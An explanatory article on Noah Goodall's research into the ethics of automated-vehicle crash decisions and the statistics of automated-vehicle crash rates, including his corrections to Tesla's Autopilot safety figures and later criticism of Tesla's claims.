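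Goodall's view of machine learning also changed. In 2014, Goodall proposed using a neural network for cases that agreed rules didn't cover. Goodall was already worried that such methods were opaque, but hoped that software would become able to explain its decisions. In 2016, Goodall presented risk management as the transparent alternative to "black box" methods, because investigators could read the car's calculations after a crash and adjust the values.

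### Two defenses of a place for trolley cases

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), the philosopher Geoff Keeling names Goodall among the critics of trolley cases and argues that uncertainty does not make the cases irrelevant. In Keeling's model, which is close to Goodall's 2014 formula, a car weights the moral value of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome. The probabilities come from elsewhere, but they are useful only once someone has decided what makes one outcome worse than another, and trolley cases help with that decision.

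Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. An automated car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate and kill the motorcyclist to save the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Most people would presumably let it brake, which suggests that doing harm is worse than allowing it. That lesson would apply even if no car ever faced this choice, much as the ideal gas law describes real gases although no gas is ideal.

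The argument succeeds against anyone who dismisses trolley cases entirely, but Goodall didn't do that. It also fits his own method, since he uses a trolley case, the helmeted motorcyclist, to show what a severity score should leave out. However, cases whose outcomes are known in advance can't show how to treat uncertainty, so they can't test Goodall's suggestion that a life should count for more as death approaches certainty. Keeling accepts that risk raises this further problem and that engineers can't use verdicts about trolley cases directly as instructions for a car.

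Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper for the National Academies, also reject the complaint about uncertainty, since a philosopher can easily describe a switch that works only 80% of the time. They base their case for "Trolley Pessimism", the view that trolley verdicts shouldn't dictate what a car does in a similar crash, on how engineers train machine-learning systems. They imagine two programmers arguing over how many unavoidable crashes to include in the training data. Including more might improve the car's behavior in those rare cases but make its ordinary driving worse, and so cause more crashes. Programmers who want to save the most lives might therefore leave such crashes out and accept that the car will occasionally hit five people when it could have hit one.

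This is a serious problem for the second phase of Goodall's 2014 plan, which would train a network on crashes and near-crashes but does not address how that training would affect the rest of its driving. It is less of a problem for software that calculates risks with an explicit formula, because engineers can change the formula without retraining the whole system.

### Planners that distribute risk

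Engineers have since built such software. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many possible paths at each time step and calculates the risk each poses to every nearby road user. As in Goodall's formula, risk is probability times harm. A neural network predicts where other people will go, which gives the probability of a collision. The researchers calculate harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an equation fitted to US crash records. It uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately left out age and gender.

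The planner then scores each path with

*J*(risk) = *w*₁(*B* − *R*) + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M*.

*B* is the average risk across road users, *E* measures how unequally the risk is spread, and *M* reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *R* reduces the weight of risks to people who created the danger themselves, for example by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero. The *w*'s set the importance of each principle. The car may exceed a maximum acceptable risk only when it has no better option. For instance, it would stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them exceeded the limit.

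Several of these terms address problems that Goodall raised. *E* and *M* can count against shifting risk onto a small car even when that lowers the average risk. *R* accounts for fault, which simple utilitarianism ignores in the crosswalk case. Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and released the code, so outsiders can inspect its values, as Goodall had asked. Someone still has to choose the weights, which the researchers allow to vary between cultures.

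Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. A driver who has the car in a blind spot can't predict its next move, and a collision may injure one party much more than the other. Their planner estimates the risk as each road user would see it. In 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and highway driving, they compared versions that minimized the risk to the car itself, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two.

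Compared with the self-protective version, the averaging version raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Protecting others without regard to the car produced the highest total risk, because it placed so much risk on the car. The averaging version was not always more cautious. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

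The passengers accept a little more risk so that people outside the car face less, as in Goodall's crosswalk case, but here the trade is made in small amounts during ordinary driving. The percentages come from the planner's own measure of risk, not counts of injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car's behavior.

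## Crash records and the safety claims made from them

Only crash records can show whether a planner that lowers risk by its own estimate also reduces crashes on the road, and much of Goodall's later work is about how to interpret those records. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which they happened, usually measured in miles. Companies and governments often publish only one of these two numbers, or differ in which events they count as crashes.

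### Miles needed to beat human drivers

Goodall's first paper on crash ethics, from 2014, already included a calculation of this kind, built on one by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. US estimates for 2009 come to one vehicle in a crash for roughly every 160,000 miles of driving. Suppose an automated car is no safer than that. If its crashes happen at random and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives its chance of covering *D* miles without one:

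P(no crash) = e^(−*D*/*m*),

where *m* is the average distance between crashes. A long clean record is evidence of better driving because a merely average car would be unlikely to produce it. For 99% confidence, that chance must fall to 1%, which happens when *D* = *m* × ln 100, or about 4.6*m*. Goodall accordingly gives 725,000 crash-free miles for crashes of every kind. One vehicle is in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles, so the car would need 300 million miles without one.

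By April 2013 Google's cars had covered 435,000 miles, with test drivers ready to intervene. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and its fleet has since far exceeded the lower figure. Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The crash-free formula no longer applies because the fleet has had crashes, but the fleet has now driven enough to compare its crash counts directly with those of human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo calculates a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes.

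According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analyzed an earlier part of this record, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Goodall's 2014 point that the safety benefit was unproven is out of date for Waymo's fleet as a whole.

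### Cars hit from behind

Comparing the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers requires counting the same events for both, but police records miss many human crashes. US surveys suggest that drivers never report 15% of injury crashes and 24% of those with only property damage. Police learn of other crashes but never enter them in a database. California, however, requires companies that test automated cars to report every crash, even a harmless bump.

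Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, describes how accounting for unrecorded crashes could reverse a comparison between Google's early test cars and human drivers. The test cars had 3.2 crashes per million miles that were serious enough to report to police. The national rate of crashes that police recorded was 1.92, which made the cars look worse than human drivers. When researchers at Virginia Tech added an estimate of the crashes that police hadn't recorded, the national rate rose to 4.2 and the cars looked better.

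Goodall avoids police records by using a naturalistic driving study, which records ordinary people driving their own cars. The largest American one, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014 with cameras and motion sensors. Analysts classified the crashes and a random sample of uneventful driving, which provides an estimate of exposure, the miles driven in each type of condition. If a fifth of the samples show rural roads and the drivers covered 10 million miles, about 2 million of those miles were rural. The study included too many young and old drivers, so Goodall weights each age group by its share of US license holders.

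The 2021 paper applies this baseline to rear-end crashes. Another driver rear-ended the test car in 73% of the crashes that occurred in autonomous mode in California. Goodall read 256 crash forms covering October 2014 to March 2020 and divided the number of these rear-end crashes by the mileage that companies must also report. Like earlier researchers, he still counted a crash as autonomous if the test driver had taken over just before the impact.

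Other drivers hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, against 3.6 times for human-driven cars. Leaving out the late takeovers lowers the automated cars' rate only to 14.5. Part of the gap comes from where companies test. In business and industrial districts, the rate for human-driven cars rises to 7.6. Waymo, which tested mostly on suburban commercial roads around Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4. This is slightly above the 95% confidence interval for human drivers in such districts, 6.1 to 9.4, although Goodall writes that it falls within it. The intervals for the two rates do overlap.

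Cruise, another developer, tested in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. The naturalistic study included too little city driving for a firm comparison, since its urban rate of 6.6 could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 16. Goodall therefore could not rule out that dense traffic alone explained Cruise's rate.

The difference was clearest for stopped cars. Drivers hit stopped automated cars 8.9 times per million miles traveled, compared with 0.6 times for human-driven cars and 1.8 times for human-driven cars in business districts. Automated cars in motion were hit 8.4 times per million miles, which did not differ significantly from human rates in urban or business districts. Goodall infers that if the cars' behavior contributes to these crashes, the cause is more likely to be when and where they stop, such as a full stop before turning right on red, than how sharply they brake.

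This explanation fits Waymo better than Cruise. Waymo's cars were stationary in 37 of their 47 rear impacts, compared with only 20 of 67 for Cruise's. Most crashes of automated test cars happened at low speed and did little damage, and Goodall cautions that a high crash rate does not necessarily mean a vehicle is dangerous.

### Which human driver to compare with

In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) objects to the common proposal that an automated car should be at least as safe as the average driver. He argues that the average includes drunk and distracted people, so a car that only matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He instead estimates how often a "model" driver crashes, meaning one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

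In the naturalistic data, model driving accounts for about 18.7% of driving but only 12.3% of crashes, so driving in general is about 1.5 times as risky as model driving (18.7 divided by 12.3). The overall rate, including very minor crashes, is 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles. Dividing by 1.5 gives 1,347 for the model driver, a third lower.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from attention. Sober driving has a rate of 2,010, barely below the average, while attentive driving has a rate of 1,350, because people were distracted in about half of the sampled driving. Alcohol would presumably matter more in a count of deaths. Drivers with a child in the back seat had a rate of 673, lower than the model driver's.

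The paper also considers how safe an automated car must be for the public to accept it. Researchers who surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, classed an automated car as tolerable if it was 75% to 80% safer than human drivers and broadly acceptable if it was 99% safer. But the US crash rates they gave respondents were only about a quarter of the official ones. In an online survey of 504 people, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted an automated car to rank between the 95th and 99th percentiles for safety. Goodall points out that because many people never crash, a car in the 99th percentile might never be permitted to crash.

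Goodall considers buses the best comparison among other forms of transport because they share the road with cars and have trained drivers and regular inspections. Bus occupants die at a rate of 0.015 per 100 million person-miles, compared with 0.28 for car occupants. But buses kill more people outside the vehicle, 1.6 per 100 million vehicle-miles compared with 0.8 for cars. A benchmark that counted only passengers would miss those deaths. Goodall repeats the warning from the ethics papers that fewer deaths overall may not justify more deaths among pedestrians.

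Goodall recommends starting with crashes of all severities because fatal crashes are too rare for a quick test. A car would need 222,400 crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well as the model driver. This is much less than the 2014 figure of 725,000 miles, although the standard is stricter. The naturalistic study counts small crashes, which happen more often, and 95% confidence requires a crash-free distance of only three times the average distance between crashes.

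### Crash reports without mileage

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers to report severe crashes involving Level 2 systems and all known crashes at Levels 3 to 5. It did not ask how far the vehicles had driven with the systems on. Goodall notes that nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports without that figure.

Goodall (2023) reviewed the main crash databases in *Comparability of Automated Vehicle Crash Databases* and concluded that their rates may be comparable only with significant filtering and adjustment, if at all. The paper recommends adding data fields to the existing databases. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about the federal reports, because a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash and several reports may describe a single crash. Researchers can still compare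 the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does using the federal reports and a national sample of crashes involving human drivers, but those two sources alone can't show which group crashes more often per mile.

For Level 2 systems, this left Tesla's quarterly reports as the only national source of crash rates. Tesla began publishing them in 2018. The reports gave the average miles between crashes for driving with Autopilot, for driving without it but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and for driving with neither. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed, and did not publish the number of crashes or the total miles.

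### Autopilot's freeway advantage

In Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, the average crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than with active safety features only. But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile with or without it. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Goodall estimates what the two rates would have been on the same mix of roads. Brad Templeton had tried a similar correction in *Forbes* in 2020, using fatality rates.

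The breakdown of driving by road type comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more made up 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot but 30% of the distance driven manually. In the naturalistic study, freeways made up 28% of the distance, and drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

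For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures work out to 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. The correction goes like this:

1. Let *r* be Autopilot's crash rate on freeways. Its rate on other roads is then 2.01*r*.
2. The published rate is a weighted average of the two, so 0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r* = 23.9. This gives *r* ≈ 22.3 on freeways and about 44.9 elsewhere.
3. With 28% of the miles on freeways and 72% elsewhere, the rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6.

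The rate for active safety barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already used a nearly typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Its average advantage over all 11 quarters falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot has the higher crash rate.

Goodall made a separate correction for age. Tesla owners were mostly between 50 and 70, and few were young drivers, who crash most. Adjusting to the ages of US drivers raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The correction matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but it affects both kinds of Tesla driving equally.

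Goodall lists several assumptions behind the calculation. The main one is that Tesla drivers' risk differs between freeways and other roads by the same factor as in the naturalistic study, with or without Autopilot. He also assumes that data collected by early 2018 from a few cars, driven mostly around Boston, represent Tesla drivers across the country for the next three years, and that a speed limit of 55 mph or more means a freeway. Finally, he assumes that two cars on the same type of road face the same risk, even if one is in heavier traffic.

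The weakest assumption is the definition of a crash. To get the factor of 2.01, Goodall combined severe crashes with others serious enough to report to police, as the closest match to Tesla's definition. But Tesla counted deployments of airbags and other restraints, and airbag crashes in the naturalistic study were slightly more frequent on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles against 26 elsewhere. With that ratio, the correction for road type would disappear and Autopilot would keep its whole advantage. The airbag rates come from only about nine crashes, too few to rely on, so the 10% is best read as evidence that road type could explain most of the difference, rather than as a measurement of Autopilot's benefit.

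Other biases might favor Autopilot even after this correction. Drivers often turn it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, both risky moments, and some safety features don't work in rain or snow.

### The figures Tesla rewrote

In January 2023 Tesla replaced its past figures, merging the two categories without Autopilot into one and changing many of the Autopilot rates by between −10.8% and +12.7%. Tesla said in a footnote that it had found events in which no restraint deployed, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Goodall recovered the old figures from the Internet Archive and compared them with the new ones in the 2024 note.

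The merged figures looked odd. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates without Autopilot were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6. An average of two rates must lie between them, and it lies closer to the one with more miles behind it. Goodall uses this to work out the share of miles with active safety features:

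(101.6 − 102.2) / (48.8 − 102.2) ≈ 0.01.

Only about 1% of the driving without Autopilot would have had active safety features on, yet Tesla's emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive. When insurance researchers checked cars of other makes at service departments, they found 93% of the front crash prevention systems turned on. Goodall also found that the new rate was higher than both old rates in eight of the 11 quarters, which no weighting of the old rates can produce without other changes to the data.

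The note's best-known figure, that cars would have driven 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them, comes from the first quarter of 2020. Goodall's two Tesla papers give conflicting active-safety rates for that quarter, so the 2021 example is safer to use.

Goodall weighs three explanations. Tesla might have put a crash in the active-safety category only if every feature was running, which is impossible because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. Tesla might have used some other rule, such as a minimum number of features, which outsiders can't check. Or the new figures might leave out some of the driving with active safety features.

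Goodall sees some evidence of missing data in how much the old rates varied. A rate based on more miles should vary less, and the active-safety rate was the steadier of the two, which suggests that it covered most of the driving. Goodall writes that removing or undercounting active-safety crashes would be the most efficient way to get Tesla's result. But removing only crashes would lower the combined rate, so Tesla would also have had to remove many of the miles. Goodall reaches no conclusion and asks Tesla for more context.

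Before the revision, Tesla's figures for early 2021 showed a crash rate about twice Autopilot's for driving with active safety only. The revised figures show a rate 4.7 times Autopilot's for driving without it. Applying Goodall's road correction to the revised figures would still leave Autopilot's crash rate about two-thirds lower, so the 10% result holds only for the figures Tesla first published.

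### Tesla's claims since 2024

Goodall discussed this work in August 2024, the month the note appeared, on the Autonocast podcast episode *Noah Goodall on Measuring ADAS Safety*. The episode introduces them as the author of "some of the only peer-reviewed work on Tesla's safety claims".

Tesla kept publishing the same kind of comparison. Electrek reported that Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 were one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, one per 993,000 miles without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. It was the third quarter in a row in which Autopilot's figure was worse than a year earlier. *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025) notes that Tesla reduced its claim from ten times safer than unassisted drivers to nine times.

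In November 2025 Tesla opened a new safety page for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced system, which also works on city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it. Safety researchers criticized the page, and Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called it "marketing puffery". Hawkins (2025) gathered expert opinions for The Verge in *Tesla is getting better about reporting FSD crash data*. A copy of the article, The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, includes Goodall's. He said that FSD seemed on the surface to be doing fairly well, but added, "I put very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions." That is a much stronger charge than the one in the 2024 note, and Goodall had been a paid expert witness against Tesla.

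A later Reuters investigation (2026) found a simpler error. Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for all crashes that needed a tow truck, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides. The claimed tenfold advantage for Autopilot and FSD together fell to about threefold.

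Benedetti did not accept even that as a measure of safety, because other differences remained. Teslas average 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features. Tesla also counts a crash only if its system was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. On its November page, Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison. This removes some of the freeway bias Goodall had tried to correct, but drivers use FSD mostly on highways too. Tesla kept the mismatched crash definitions and claimed that FSD was seven times safer than the average driver.

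Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions, and NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office cited the Reuters investigation in a letter to NHTSA about Tesla's statistics. The senator wrote that claims as broad as Tesla's suggest that the company has rigorous data to justify them.
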